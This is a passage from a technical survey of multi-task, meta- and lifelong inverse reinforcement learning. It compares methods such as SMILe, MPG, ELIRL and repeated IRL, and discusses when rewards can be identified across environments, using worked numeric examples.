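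SMILe shares a discriminator and a policy between tasks, but it does not produce a separate reward that can train a new policy. Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues themselves write that adversarial methods that recover only a policy are more accurately called imitation learning.

The most interesting experiment trained SMILe on 50 versions of a walking robot with different physical properties and tested it on 25 more, with one demonstration each. On a scale where 0 is a policy trained on the standard robot and 1 is the expert for each version, SMILe scored 0.71. A behavioural cloning network with the same input scored −0.40, and a version of DAgger scored 0.28. A network can therefore learn to infer a robot's dynamics from a demonstration, as the slippery-grid example suggested for one-shot imitation.

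SMILe also did much better than cloning at matching a demonstrated running speed. After training on 31 speeds between 0 and 3, with four demonstrations of each, its average error was 0.18, against 0.93 for cloning. It was less successful when it had to combine several demonstrations. In one experiment, a robot had to use up to eight demonstrations to work out a rule for sorting pairs of vectors, then walk to the matching target. After training on 64 such rules, SMILe chose correctly in 68% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing.

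### What the training tasks have in common

All five methods keep the actions the same in their experiments, but they differ in what else they hold fixed and how many tasks they need.

| Method | What tasks share | Training tasks | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline reward | One reward per demonstrator | Up to 16, learned together | The states, since the method compares rewards state by state; it also needs known dynamics |
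| Pull towards the mean | The average reward | 2 besides the target | States, actions, dynamics, discount factor and starting positions |
| MandRIL | Initial weights of the reward network | 1,004 in the houses | The format of the images; layouts may differ, but the dynamics of each must be known |
| PEMIRL | Inference network, reward network and policy | 100, or 2 for the ant | States, actions, dynamics and starting positions during training |
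| SMILe | Encoder, discriminator and policy | 31 to 64 | The format of states and actions; dynamics may differ |

A method that allows more variation between tasks generally has to be trained on that variation. The simple penalty needs only two supporting tasks because everything except the reward is identical. MandRIL works in a new house, but only after training on about a thousand tasks in other houses. PEMIRL is a partial exception because its reward still worked under dynamics absent from training, but only after a lot of practice in the new conditions.

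### Using recordings without their environments

In *Generalize and Guide*, Liu and Zhang (2026) object that meta-IRL typically has to run its policy in the environments of the training tasks. A laboratory may, for example, have recordings of robots cleaning many differently furnished rooms but no practical way to rebuild the rooms. The objection is fair against MandRIL and SMILe, whose training environments can differ. It has less force against PEMIRL, whose tasks all share one environment, because a learner that can practise the new task there can also practise the training tasks.

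Their method, MPG, practises only in the environment of the new task. It uses recordings of related tasks, a few demonstrations of the new one, and a reward with two parts:

R(s,a,s′) = d(s,a) + λ[p(s) − p(s′)]

The first part, d, comes from a discriminator that takes a demonstration, a state and an action, and estimates how likely the action is to have come from an expert at the demonstrated task. Its positive examples pair a demonstration with actions from the same task, and its negative examples use actions from other tasks or from the learner's own policy. The discriminator thus learns from the related tasks what makes an action fit a demonstration.

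The second part guides the learner back to expert states when it leaves them. The function p estimates how many steps a state is from the nearest expert state (Liu and Zhang call it proximity, although higher values mean further away). Training raises p in every state the learner visits, but keeps it at 0 in expert states and lets it fall by at most ζ in one observed step. If the learner has reached an expert state from the same starting state in 50 steps on one occasion and 30 on another, p can be at most 30ζ in that starting state. With the paper's values of ζ = 0.001 and λ = 100, each step closer gives a bonus of 0.1. Without discounting, and if p stays fixed, these bonuses are potential-based shaping, so moving back and forth adds no net reward.

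The experiments covered a maze, block stacking and seven manipulation tasks, with 2 to 25 demonstrations of the new task. The maze and block stacking had three related tasks, and each manipulation task had ten, with 200 recordings per related task. MPG succeeded in 81.2% of trials on average and had the highest success rate on eight of the nine tasks. Picking the best of the nine other methods for each task gives an average of 56.5%.

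MPG's advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Each task had only five runs, and in six of MPG's eight wins, its 95% interval overlaps with the runner-up's. For locking a door, MPG's result was 57.6 ± 31.8 and the runner-up's was 52.0 ± 16.7.

PEMIRL averaged 11.0%, but this is weak evidence against meta-IRL. PEMIRL divided a fixed training budget among all the tasks, and it had at most ten related tasks instead of 100. It also assumes that tasks share the same dynamics, which the manipulation tasks do not. Liu and Zhang started every method except PEMIRL from a policy trained by behavioural cloning, and added a cloning term to those methods' training. The result suggests, as they explain it, that meta-IRL is inefficient for learning a single task on a limited budget, but it does not show how well meta-IRL works with a suitable set of training tasks.

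In experiments that removed parts of MPG, the version without the related recordings did about as well in most tasks as the version with p alone, so the discriminator was useful mainly because of the other tasks. Block stacking improved when the number of related tasks rose from two to four but not when it rose to eight, and the number made almost no difference for pulling a lever. MPG can therefore work with far fewer tasks than MandRIL, although it still uses 600 to 2,000 recordings of them. All tasks must have the same states and actions, and the recordings must come from the same kind of robot. Liu and Zhang hope that large pre-trained language and vision models will loosen these requirements.

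MPG's reward keeps changing along with the policy. Liu and Zhang acknowledge that it cannot train a new policy from scratch, whereas PEMIRL's reward can. DVD, another method they tested, finishes training the reward first and then leaves it fixed. It succeeded in only 14.6% of trials, which they attribute to policies that exploited errors in the fixed reward. Updating the reward during practice corrects such errors, but the finished reward then works only with the policy that helped to train it.

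## Learning tasks one after another with shared reward components

Most of the methods so far need their training tasks in advance, and few keep learning from new tasks afterwards. Mendez and colleagues wanted a robot to learn from each new task and also get better at the old ones. Their method, Efficient Lifelong IRL (ELIRL), keeps a small set of *reward components*, builds each task's reward from them, and revises them after every task.

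### Rewards built from components

Suppose a grid contains red, green and blue objects, and each object changes the reward of all cells up to two steps away. Six features record whether a cell is one step or two steps from an object of each colour. The learner has three components, one per colour:

| Feature | Red component | Green component | Blue component | Weights for coefficients (4, −6, 0) |
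|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step from red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Two steps from red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| One step from green | 0 | 1 | 0 | −6 |
| Two steps from green | 0 | 1 | 0 | −6 |
| One step from blue | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two steps from blue | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The components form a matrix L, with one row per feature and one column per component. Each task has a short list of coefficients s, and its reward weights are

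θ = Ls

In the table's task, red is good, green is bad and blue doesn't matter. A second task with coefficients (0, 3, −5) has weights (0, 0, 3, 3, −5, −5). The two tasks disagree about every colour, so pulling their rewards towards a common mean, as Gleave and Habryka do, would make both worse. In both tasks, though, an object's influence reaches two steps in every direction.

A learner that already has the shared components has much less to learn about each new task. The main grid experiment in the ELIRL paper has 217 features and 100 tasks, so learning each task separately would require 21,700 weights. With five shared components, there are 1,085 numbers in L and 500 coefficients.

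Mangin and Oudeyer had already outlined this idea for IRL in a one-page workshop abstract, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of a Dictionary of Primitive Tasks* (2013), and followed it with a longer draft, *Feature learning for multi-task inverse reinforcement learning* (2014). Their learner alternates between improving the components and improving the coefficients, holding the other fixed each time. They trained it on up to 100 tasks on a 10 × 10 grid, with rewards that mixed five hidden components, then gave it a single 10-step demonstration of each new task.

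For a new task, Mangin and Oudeyer keep the components and fit only five coefficients, whereas a single-task learner must fit 400 rewards, one for each combination of cell and move. Their learner's policies came closer to optimal than the single-task learner's because the coefficients also determine the reward in cells the demonstration never reaches. All tasks had the same states, actions and transition probabilities.

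Mendez and colleagues describe this work as batch learning that "appears to be incomplete and unpublished". The draft remained a preprint, but it contains a full algorithm and two experiments. The term "batch" fits the components, which stay fixed after training, but new tasks can arrive one at a time.

### Four steps for a new task

ELIRL handles each new task as follows:

1. Run single-task maximum entropy IRL on the demonstrations, ignoring all earlier tasks. Call the resulting weights α.
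2. Solve the environment for a policy under α, sample paths from it, and compute how the feature counts vary and covary between paths. This gives a matrix H.
3. Find the coefficients s that minimise (α − Ls)ᵀ H (α − Ls) + μ Σⱼ|sⱼ|.
4. Change L to minimise the squared error from step 3, averaged over all tasks so far, plus a penalty on large entries of L.

H is the *curvature* of the likelihood, which measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from the single-task estimate α. Ls has to stay close to α where the curvature is high, but the components can move it further away where the curvature is low.

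Suppose the learner already has the three colour components and receives a new task. To keep the arithmetic short, assume H has no covariances and μ is 2.

| Feature | Single-task weight | Curvature | Weight after step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from red | 4.5 | 9 | 4 |
| Two steps from red | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| One step from green | −7 | 5 | −6 |
| Two steps from green | −2 | 1 | −6 |
| One step from blue | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
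| Two steps from blue | −0.4 | 1 | 0 |

The coefficient for red is a weighted average of 4.5 and 0.5, which is 4.1, and the penalty reduces it to 4. The demonstrations gave little information about cells two steps from red, so the weight there changes from 0.5 to 4. For blue, the weighted average is 0.1, and the penalty sets it to exactly zero. A penalty on absolute values sets small coefficients to zero, whereas a penalty on squares would only shrink them. Each task therefore uses few components, which favors components that other tasks can reuse.

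The curvature also deals with a problem that Mangin and Oudeyer ran into. They tried fitting every task separately and extracting components from the results with principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, but the components were poor. They suggest that the distance between two reward vectors means little in IRL, since rewards that look very different can lead to the same behaviour. ELIRL also fits each task separately first, but it measures distance with H. A change in the weights that adds the same amount to the reward of every path doesn't affect the likelihood, so its curvature is zero and it adds no penalty in step 3.

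But the approximation is only accurate near α. At the fork with a wet and a dry branch, if one walk in 150 takes the wet branch, its fitted weight is about −5 and the curvature is 0.0066, compared with 0.16 if 20% of walks take it. If the components move the weight from −5 to 0, the standard second-order approximation gives a loss in average log-likelihood of 0.08, but the actual loss is 0.65. A very consistent demonstrator can therefore have too little influence on the coefficients.

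H doesn't account for the number of demonstrations either. Mendez and colleagues average the likelihood within each task so that all tasks count equally, so an estimate from one demonstration has as much influence as the same estimate from 256. This made no difference in their experiments, because all tasks within an experiment had the same number of demonstrations.

### Why the hundredth task takes no longer than the first

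Refitting all tasks whenever a new one arrived would require 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 runs of single-task IRL for 100 tasks. At the 16.6 seconds per run that Mendez and colleagues report, this would take about 23 hours. ELIRL needs 100 runs, or 28 minutes, plus its own computations.

Step 4 still uses information from all earlier tasks, but the learner can summarise them in running totals. With one feature, one component, a curvature of 1 in every task and no penalty on L, the best L is the sum of s × α over the tasks divided by the sum of s². If the first two tasks have coefficients s of 2 and 1 and single-task weights α of 4 and 2.3, the sums are 10.3 and 5, and L is 2.06. A third task with a coefficient of 3 and a weight of 6.6 adds 19.8 to the first sum and 9 to the second, so the learner can update L to 2.15 without revisiting the first two tasks.

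*ELLA* (Ruvolo and Eaton, 2013) introduced this method for ordinary prediction problems. With many features and components, the totals are a matrix and a vector. For 217 features and five components, the matrix has about 1.2 million entries, regardless of the number of tasks. Updating L takes time proportional to k²d³, where k is the number of components and d is the number of features. Doubling the number of features makes this step eight times slower, but adding tasks doesn't affect it.

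The totals are valid only if the coefficients of earlier tasks stay fixed, even though L keeps changing. Ruvolo and Eaton prove that keeping them fixed does little harm in the long run, because the change in L shrinks in proportion to 1/N after N tasks. On land mine detection, facial expressions and exam scores, their learner was nearly as accurate as one that trained on all tasks together, and over 1,000 times faster.

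Their proof assumes that tasks are independent draws from one fixed distribution. A householder who teaches kitchen chores for a year and then starts on the garden would violate this assumption. By then the components would change slowly, and step 3 would have to express the first garden task using components learned from kitchen chores. ELIRL also fixes the number of components in advance. Choi and Kim's method can add a new reward when a task doesn't fit the existing ones, and FLAIR can add a new strategy, but ELIRL uses Ls even if α fits the demonstrations much better.

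### A hundred grids and a hundred drivers

Mendez and colleagues tested ELIRL on two simulated problems. *Objectworld* is a 32 × 32 grid with coloured objects in random cells. In each task, two to four of the five outer colours had a random reward between −10 and 5, which applied to the 5 × 5 area around each object of that colour. Each object also had one of two inner colours, which were irrelevant. In *Highway*, 100 drivers on a three-lane road each had a preferred lane and speed, and the strength of each preference was random. In both problems, an action had a random outcome 30% of the time.

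The researchers trained the components on 10 to 100 tasks and evaluated the learner on all 100, each in a new random layout. The learner received 32 demonstrations per task in Objectworld and 256 in Highway, each 16 steps long. They compared the learner with its single-task base learner and with Gaussian process IRL (GPIRL), a stronger single-task method that can learn non-linear rewards.

After training on enough tasks, ELIRL learned more accurate reward functions than the base learner, and policies trained on those functions collected more reward. Each component had specialised in the area around one colour or a few, such as green and yellow together. GPIRL took 1,008 seconds per task in Objectworld and 392 in Highway, about 59 and 18 times as long as ELIRL.

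Learning new tasks also improved the learned rewards of most earlier ones, an effect known as *reverse transfer*. The rewards of some of the earliest tasks got worse, probably because the coefficients were fixed. The researchers had used the single-task weights of the first k tasks as the initial components, so the first coefficients referred to components that later changed a great deal.

They therefore added an optional step, in which the robot repeats step 3 with the current components and the stored α and H before it performs an old task. This took about a hundredth of a second, reduced the harm to the earliest tasks and increased the gains on others. With this step, ELIRL also did better than GPIRL. However, storing α and H for every task makes memory use grow with the number of tasks. For 217 features, α and H together have 47,306 entries per task, so 100 tasks require about 4.7 million.

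According to the paper's abstract, lifelong learning reduces the number of demonstrations a user must give. The experiments don't test this directly, because they never vary the number of demonstrations for a given problem. They show that accuracy improves with the same number, so a reduction seems likely, but its size is unknown. The design also limits the reduction, because in step 1 the learner has to estimate 217 weights from the new demonstrations, without using earlier tasks, before it can use its five or so components.

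### The comparison with EM clustering

Mendez and colleagues left other multi-task methods out of the main experiments because some assume a shared state space and are too slow for more than a few tasks, while others cover only different experts' approaches to one task. The second description refers to Tanwani and Billard's method and is fair, but Mendez and colleagues also say that this method reuses learned reward functions, when it actually reuses policies.

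The only direct comparison is with EM clustering. It took too long to run on the full Objectworld, so the researchers shrank the problem to 30 tasks on an 8 × 8 grid with three outer colours, and kept the objects in the same cells in every task. Each task had five demonstrations. EM clustering received all 30 tasks at once, which was meant to reduce its computing time.

| Method | Seconds per task |
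|---|---|
| Single-task maximum entropy IRL | 1.07 |
| ELIRL | 1.10 |
| EM clustering | 1,239 |

ELIRL's rewards were also more accurate. For all 30 tasks, it needed about 33 seconds and EM clustering more than ten hours.

A gap this large probably comes more from the speed of each IRL run than from how the methods share knowledge. The 2011 puddle experiment used five clusters and ten rounds of EM, or 50 IRL runs for the whole batch, while ELIRL needs 30 runs for 30 tasks. Even with a separate cluster for every task, ten rounds would take 300 runs, ten times as many as ELIRL. The measured ratio is over 1,100, so the remaining factor of 100 or more must come from additional rounds or slower runs. The slower runs could be due to the single-task method, its settings or the code. The EM clustering code came from BURLAP, a Java library. The paper doesn't give the number of clusters or rounds.

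The accuracy result is easier to explain because each task had its own random combination of colour rewards, which suits a method that combines components. A clustering method has to give every task in a cluster the same reward, so it cannot fit all the tasks with fewer than 30 clusters. Clustering would be a more natural model for the puddle grid, which has two experts. ELIRL also requires demonstrations to be labelled by task, whereas EM clustering was designed to infer which demonstrations belong to the same task.

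### Tasks described by different features

Basic ELIRL needs the same features in every task, because L has one row per feature. For tasks with different features, Mendez and colleagues adapt a 2015 method for sharing policies, by Bou Ammar, Eaton and colleagues, in *Autonomous Cross-Domain Knowledge Transfer in Lifelong Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*. They divide the tasks into groups that each have their own features, and give group g a *projection matrix* Ψ_g:

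θ = Ψ_g L s

The matrix sizes printed in the appendix do not fit together. It gives L as d × k and Ψ_g as d_g × k, where d_g is the number of features in group g. To multiply Ψ_g by L, the number of columns of Ψ_g must equal the number of rows of L, which would require d = k. Bou Ammar and colleagues use sizes that work:

| Quantity | Size | Shared by |
|---|---|---|
| Ψ_g | d_g × d | All tasks in group g |
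| L | d × k | All tasks |
| s | k × 1 | Nobody, since each task has its own |

Here d is the size of an internal space that all groups share, not the number of features, and the researcher chooses it. With d = 4 and k = 3, a group with six features has a 6 × 4 projection and a group with ten features has a 10 × 4 projection. Both can use the same 4 × 3 matrix L, and multiplying out gives six weights for a task in the first group and ten for a task in the second.

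The product Ψ_g L is the group's own set of components. If d is at least k and the columns of L are independent, L does not restrict this set, because some projection Ψ_g can produce any components the group needs. For example, suppose there is just one component and L is the single number 2. If the best component for some group is (4, −6), then Ψ_g = (2, −3) produces it exactly. In such cases, sharing between groups has to come from the penalties on the size of Ψ_g and L, which favour some components over others.

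The cross-domain test used 40 groups of Objectworld tasks, with grid sizes from 5 to 24 and either three or five outer colours. Each group had ten tasks, each with 16 demonstrations. Learning across groups gave more accurate rewards than learning within each group alone. Recomputing the coefficients of old tasks also helped, because a task from another group could change L considerably. For this test, the researchers report only the accuracy of the rewards, not how well the resulting policies performed.

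These groups are still similar, since they all consist of grids with coloured objects and a reward that applies to an area around each object. Bou Ammar and colleagues aimed at greater differences and tested their method on dynamical systems that included bicycles and helicopters, but they shared policies and had a reward function for each task.

Maximum entropy IRL, the single-task learner in step 1, has to evaluate the policy in every state, which is impossible when states are continuous. A further extension replaces it with a learner that approximates the likelihood from the reward's slope and curvature around the demonstrated actions. This learner therefore assumes only that small changes to those actions would not have been better, though it also requires deterministic dynamics. On 50 navigation tasks on a continuous plane, ELIRL did better than this learner alone once it had trained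 on enough tasks.

### How distinct the spaces can be

Mendez and colleagues state that their method, unlike existing work, can handle distinct state and action spaces. This is true of the basic algorithm in one respect, because only steps 1 and 2 involve states and actions, and they deal with one task at a time. The later steps work with α and H, whose sizes depend only on the number of features. Grids with different sizes, moves or transition probabilities could therefore share components.

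The main experiments test much less than this. All Objectworld tasks had 32 × 32 cells and the same five actions, but the positions of the objects varied. The paper counts this as a change of state space, although the cells stayed the same and their features changed. The cross-domain test varied the grid size, but no experiment in the paper used different actions for different tasks.

The freedom also depends on information that someone must supply. The basic version needs features that mean the same thing in every task, and the extension needs each task labeled with its group. A robot with a new kind of sensor would start a new group with an untrained projection matrix. The maximum entropy learner needs the transition probabilities of every environment, including the new one. Since the inner loop runs separately for every task, a single large task takes no less computation than before.

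ELIRL is not a one-shot method either. The fewest demonstrations per task in its discrete experiments was five, on the 8 × 8 grid. With a single demonstration, step 1 can make a weight diverge, as it did for the wet branch after one dry walk, and the curvature would then fall towards zero. The 2014 draft avoids this for new tasks by fitting the coefficients directly to the demonstration. Combining that with ELIRL's running totals looks possible in principle, though updating the totals also requires an α and an H for each new task.

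### Lifelong methods since 2018

*Lifelong Policy Gradient Learning of Factored Policies for Faster Training Without Forgetting* (2020), from the same research group, applies a similar idea to policies. According to the paper, earlier lifelong methods could improve a policy only after its initial training. The new method searches directly over combinations of shared components, so it can use earlier knowledge from the start of a task. It learned several benchmark tasks with less experience than separate training required. An IRL version would fit a handful of coefficients in step 1 instead of 217 weights, which could also reduce the number of demonstrations needed.

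Most later work on rewards shares something other than reward components. Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021) use recordings of several agents with unknown goals and different levels of skill. Their multi-task IRL algorithm learns state features that all the agents share, and a separate reward and policy for each agent. It doesn't need the hand-made features that ELIRL depends on, but the agents must all act in the same environment. FLAIR, by Chen and colleagues, does learn in sequence, but it shares a single task reward rather than a set of components.

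*Cross-Domain Lifelong Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Sensor Networks* (2025) still uses the product of three matrices to share policies between sensor networks with different inputs and outputs, and its matrix sizes match those of the 2015 method. For rewards, however, no newer IRL method up to 2026 seems to revise a set of shared components after each task.

Robotics research on sequential learning has largely turned to copying actions. *FAN* (2026) trains one policy on a series of manipulation tasks when the demonstrations of earlier tasks are no longer fully available. ELIRL handles the same restriction by storing α and H instead of the demonstrations. But *FAN* does not infer rewards, and its tasks share states, actions, dynamics and a time limit, so only the starting positions and goals can change.

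## What happens when states, actions or dynamics differ between tasks

In the table below, "for training" means that a method needs a batch of tasks first and can then handle new ones one at a time. "No" means that the published algorithm does not need the assumption, even if no experiment tested this.

| Method | Same states | Same actions | Same dynamics | Same features | All tasks at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
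| Bayesian multitask IRL | Yes | Yes | No, but one distribution | None used | Yes |
| EM and Dirichlet process clustering | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Policy reuse (Tanwani and Billard) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| FLAIR | Yes | Yes | Yes | None used | No |
| Block stacking (Duan and colleagues) | No, same object types | Yes | Yes | None used | For training |
| Meta-learned imitation (Finn and colleagues) | Same image format | Yes | No | None used | For training |
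| Pull towards the mean (Gleave and Habryka) | Yes | Yes | Yes | None used | Yes |
| MandRIL | Same image format | Yes | No, but known | Learned | For training |
| PEMIRL | Yes | Yes | For training | Learned | For training |
| SMILe | Same format | Same format | No | Learned | For training |
| ELIRL | No | No | No | Yes, within a group | No |

### New states

A reward stored as weights for ground, puddle and goal still applies when the puddle grid grows from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8, but a reward stored cell by cell leaves at least 39 of the 64 cells without a reward.

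But the same feature can mean different things in different tasks. Suppose one feature is the distance to a goal in the corner, divided by the longest distance on the grid so that it stays between 0 and 1. The longest distance is 8 moves on the small grid and 14 on the large one. With a weight of −8, each extra move of distance lowers the reward by 1 on the small grid but only by 0.57 on the large one. The puddle weight is the same on both, so the walker on the large grid will accept longer detours to avoid puddles. Such rescaling is common, since some methods, including Tanwani and Billard's, assume features between 0 and 1.

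### Actions that the learner does not have

Suppose the expert can move diagonally and the learner only north, south, east and west. The expert steps north-east, and the learner wants the probability of that step under a candidate reward. The Boltzmann policy gives it as

exp(βQ(s, north-east)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s,b))

but the learner has no value for Q(s, north-east), because its environment has no transition probabilities for that move. The likelihood is therefore undefined. Setting it to zero does not help. A single zero makes the probability of the whole demonstration zero under every reward, and the E step of EM clustering then divides zero by zero.

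The learner could translate the diagonal step into a step north and a step east, in either order. But suppose the expert moved diagonally to avoid two puddles, one directly north and one directly east. Both translations go through a puddle, so the learner would wrongly conclude that the expert does not mind getting wet.

A safer approach is to compute the likelihood with the expert's own actions and dynamics, and to use the learner's only when planning with the learned reward. Every demonstrated action then has a probability. ELIRL could work this way because it handles states and actions separately for each task. The approach requires the learner to know what the expert could do, and the reward must not depend on particular actions.

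A correctly inferred reward can call for different behaviour when the dynamics differ. Suppose ground has a weight of −1 and the goal a weight of 10, with γ = 0.9, and staying at home has a value of 0. The diagonal walker crosses the 5 × 5 grid in four moves, for a value of 3.1, so the trip is worthwhile. The other walker needs eight moves, for a value of −1.4, so it should stay at home rather than copy the expert, even though both walkers have the same reward.

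### The same moves with different results

A change in dynamics is harder to notice, because the learner can compute every quantity it needs and still get the wrong policy. Suppose a walker at a fork can turn left to a café or right to a pond, both of which end the walk. The café is worth 2 and the pond 0, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9. The expert maximises reward plus an entropy bonus with weight λ = 1. The Q-values are 1.8 for turning left and 0 for turning right, so the expert turns left 86% of the time.

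The formula that Cao and colleagues prove gives every reward that produces exactly this policy. Some of these rewards differ only in a number c:

- reaching the café earns c, and reaching the pond earns 0
- turning left earns −0.15 − 0.9c
- turning right earns −1.95

With c = 2, both turns earn −1.95. This is the true reward plus a penalty at the fork that the walker cannot avoid.

Now someone reroutes the paths so that left leads to the pond and right leads to the café. The Q-value of turning right is then 1.8(c − 1) higher than that of turning left.

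| c | Chance of choosing the café, old paths | Chance of choosing the café, new paths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 14% |
| 1 | 86% | 50% |
| 2 (true reward) | 86% | 86% |
| 3 | 86% | 97% |

At c = 0, all the reward is for turning left, so the walker now usually ends up at the pond. More demonstrations at the old fork would not help distinguish the four rewards, because they all predict the same behaviour there.

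If the learner assumes that rewards depend only on the place, the two turns must earn the same amount, which is true only when c = 2. PEMIRL makes this assumption, which may partly explain why its reward still worked after the dynamics changed.

The assumption is not always enough, though. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if some third state has one action that can lead to each, and they extend the links through chains of states. If every move succeeds, one expert's policy determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. (The original paper on adversarial IRL had given a similar condition. Cao and colleagues write that it leaves the role of the actions unclear, and that on some readings it is too weak.)

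A grid coloured like a chessboard fails this test if every move leads to a neighbouring cell. Each move then switches colour, so no black cell is linked to a white one. Adding 1 to the reward of every black cell and subtracting 1/γ, or 1.11, from that of every white one leaves the best policy unchanged, because the changes cancel out in pairs on an endless walk. But if the agent can later stand still, it can collect the extra 1 at every step by staying on a black cell. This adds up to 10 after discounting, which may be enough to keep it from moving.

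### Counting the solutions

Mendez and colleagues claim that separate state and action spaces would make some earlier methods infeasible for many tasks. One can test this by counting how often a clustering method has to solve an environment. Suppose there are N tasks and K clusters, EM runs for R rounds, and each IRL run takes G gradient steps, each requiring one solution of the environment. The last column uses N = 100, K = 5, R = 10 and G = 100.

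| Method | Solutions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate IRL for each task | N × G | 10,000 |
| ELIRL | N × (G + 1) | 10,100 |
| Clustering, one common environment | R × K × G | 5,000 |
| Clustering, a different environment for each task | R × K × G × N | 500,000 |

In a common environment, clustering can therefore need fewer solutions than separate IRL, but a hundred separate environments multiply its count by 100.

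Mendez and colleagues measured 16.6 seconds for a single-task run on a 32 × 32 grid. If each run takes 100 steps, 500,000 solutions would take about 23 hours, which is slow but feasible, and running them in parallel would shorten this. Once the E step has assigned a demonstration almost entirely to one cluster, the M step can also skip that demonstration's environment for the other clusters. If the assignments are this clear from the start, the learner needs about 105,000 solutions, which would take just under five hours.

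"Infeasible" seems too strong for one batch of tasks and a reasonably fast program. The claim is much stronger when tasks arrive one at a time, because rerunning the full clustering after each of 100 tasks would take about 48 days. It also holds for the code that Mendez and colleagues tested, which took more than ten hours for 30 tasks in a single environment and so would need about 13 days for 30 environments.

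The number that matters is how many different environments there are. A hundred tasks on four maps need only 20,000 solutions.

### What a second environment reveals

The learner can also use the rerouted fork to find the true reward. If it sees the same expert turn right there 86% of the time, only c = 2 fits both demonstrations. Demonstrations under different dynamics can therefore add information that no amount of data from one environment contains.

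Cao and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Each expert's policy gives an expression for the reward, and if the reward is the same, the two expressions must be equal:

λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)]

Each pair of state and action gives one equation, and the unknowns are the values of v₁ and v₂ at each state. The 5 × 5 grid with four moves has 100 equations in 50 unknowns if the goal counts as an ordinary cell. Adding a constant to every reward never changes the policy, so the equations can determine at most 49 independent quantities. If they determine all 49, they also determine the reward up to that constant.

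Rolland, Viano and colleagues state this as a rank condition in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For |S| states, the matrix of the equations must have rank 2|S| − 1. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient, and that it is equivalent to Cao and colleagues' condition, which is harder to check.

The theorem assumes that both experts have the same reward, states and actions, and that both maximise reward plus a randomness bonus of known size. It also assumes that the learner knows the experts' policies and the transition probabilities exactly. The environments may differ in their dynamics, their discount factors or both.

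Cao and colleagues tested the idea on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions. With one expert whose discount factor was 0.95, their program reproduced the policy almost perfectly from six starting points but did not find the true reward. Adding a policy for a discount factor of 0.25 made the errors about ten times smaller. Rolland and colleagues used a 100-cell grid in which one expert's moves were replaced by random ones 20% of the time and the other's 40% of the time. This difference alone was enough to recover the reward up to a constant.

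In practice, learners must estimate the transition probabilities, and small errors can change a matrix's rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a threshold that the matrix's second-smallest singular value must exceed. This value measures how close the matrix is to losing more rank. With four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and estimates within 0.01 of the truth (in the spectral norm), the threshold is about 0.025.

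Some rewards cannot be fully identified, however many experts the learner observes. If the state includes something that no action affects, such as the wind, adding a bonus for wind from the north to the reward doesn't change any expert's behaviour. Rolland and colleagues prove that such a variable prevents full identification unless the learner restricts the form of the reward.

However, a learner may not need the full reward to act optimally. At the fork, the two demonstrations determine how much better the café is than the pond, but not how much the walker likes being at the fork, which doesn't affect where it should turn. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward that fits the observed experts gives an optimal policy in a new environment if and only if an expert there would constrain the reward no further.

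In a test of this on a 400-state grid with wind, four experts, each with a different wind pattern, were enough to infer a reward that led to optimal policies under new wind patterns. Further experts added nothing, although the inferred reward still differed from the true one.

Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of known features can make full identification possible again. In a model of a firm's investments, also with 400 states, the matrix for two experts had a rank of 552, short of the required 799. With three known features, the enlarged matrix reached its full rank of 803, and Rolland and colleagues could recover the weights exactly.

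### Learning a person's reward over many tasks

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) counts how many demonstrations a learner needs when one person does many tasks. The person has an unknown reward θ that applies in every task, such as a driver's reward for being courteous to pedestrians. Each task adds a known reward R, such as one for parking the car, and the person acts optimally for θ + R. All tasks have the same states, actions and discount factor. The dynamics and starting states can differ between tasks, but the learner knows them in advance.

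If the learner can choose the tasks, it needs surprisingly few. Amin and colleagues use an environment where the person can either stay in a cell forever or move to a reference cell worth 0. Suppose a cell has an unknown reward of 0.3, and all rewards lie between −1 and 1:

1. With a task reward of 0, the person stays, so θ is at least 0.
2. With −0.5, the person leaves, so θ is at most 0.5.
3. With −0.25, the person stays, so θ is at least 0.25.

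Each demonstration halves the remaining range of possible rewards for every cell at once, so seven are enough to find every reward to within 0.01, whether the grid has 25 cells or 10,000. However, each demonstration must reveal how often the person's policy visits every cell, and a single recorded walk does not provide this information.

Usually the learner cannot choose its tasks. Amin and colleagues then let an opponent pick them, and count a mistake whenever the learner's policy falls more than ε short of the best one. Value here means the discounted average reward per step. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains all the rewards still possible, and acts on the one at its centre. After a mistake, the person demonstrates the right policy. This policy is better than the learner's under the true reward but no better under the central one, so the learner can discard about half of the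 ellipsoid and enclose the rest in a smaller one. With d unknown numbers in the reward, the total number of mistakes is at most

2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε)

With ε = 0.1, the learner makes at most 101 mistakes on the puddle grid with its three weights. If each cell has a separate reward, fixing the reference cell leaves 24 unknowns, and the limit rises to about 6,300 mistakes. These are worst cases, but Amin and colleagues also prove that no learner can avoid making a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε). If the person demonstrates single walks, starting from the state where the learner went wrong, the upper bound grows by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

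In the version with features, the bound does not depend on the number of states, and each task can have its own feature map. The proof uses only the policies' feature expectations, so it seems to work for grids of different sizes too, although Amin and colleagues assume a shared space throughout.

The learner may make few mistakes without ever identifying θ. If the same task keeps recurring, the learner can copy the demonstrated policy and learn nothing more about the reward.

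All these results require the reward to stay the same or change in a known way while the environment varies. Most methods in the opening table infer a different reward for each task. If every task has its own reward and dynamics, each reward appears in only one environment, so the theorems about two experts do not apply. ELIRL's shared components are an intermediate case, because the same component can appear in many environments. Varied dynamics might help identify such components, but none of these papers proves it.

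### Learning from a different body

When a demonstrator has a different body, or *embodiment*, the states, actions and dynamics usually all differ. A human arm and a robot arm have different joints, so even a list of joint angles means something different for each.

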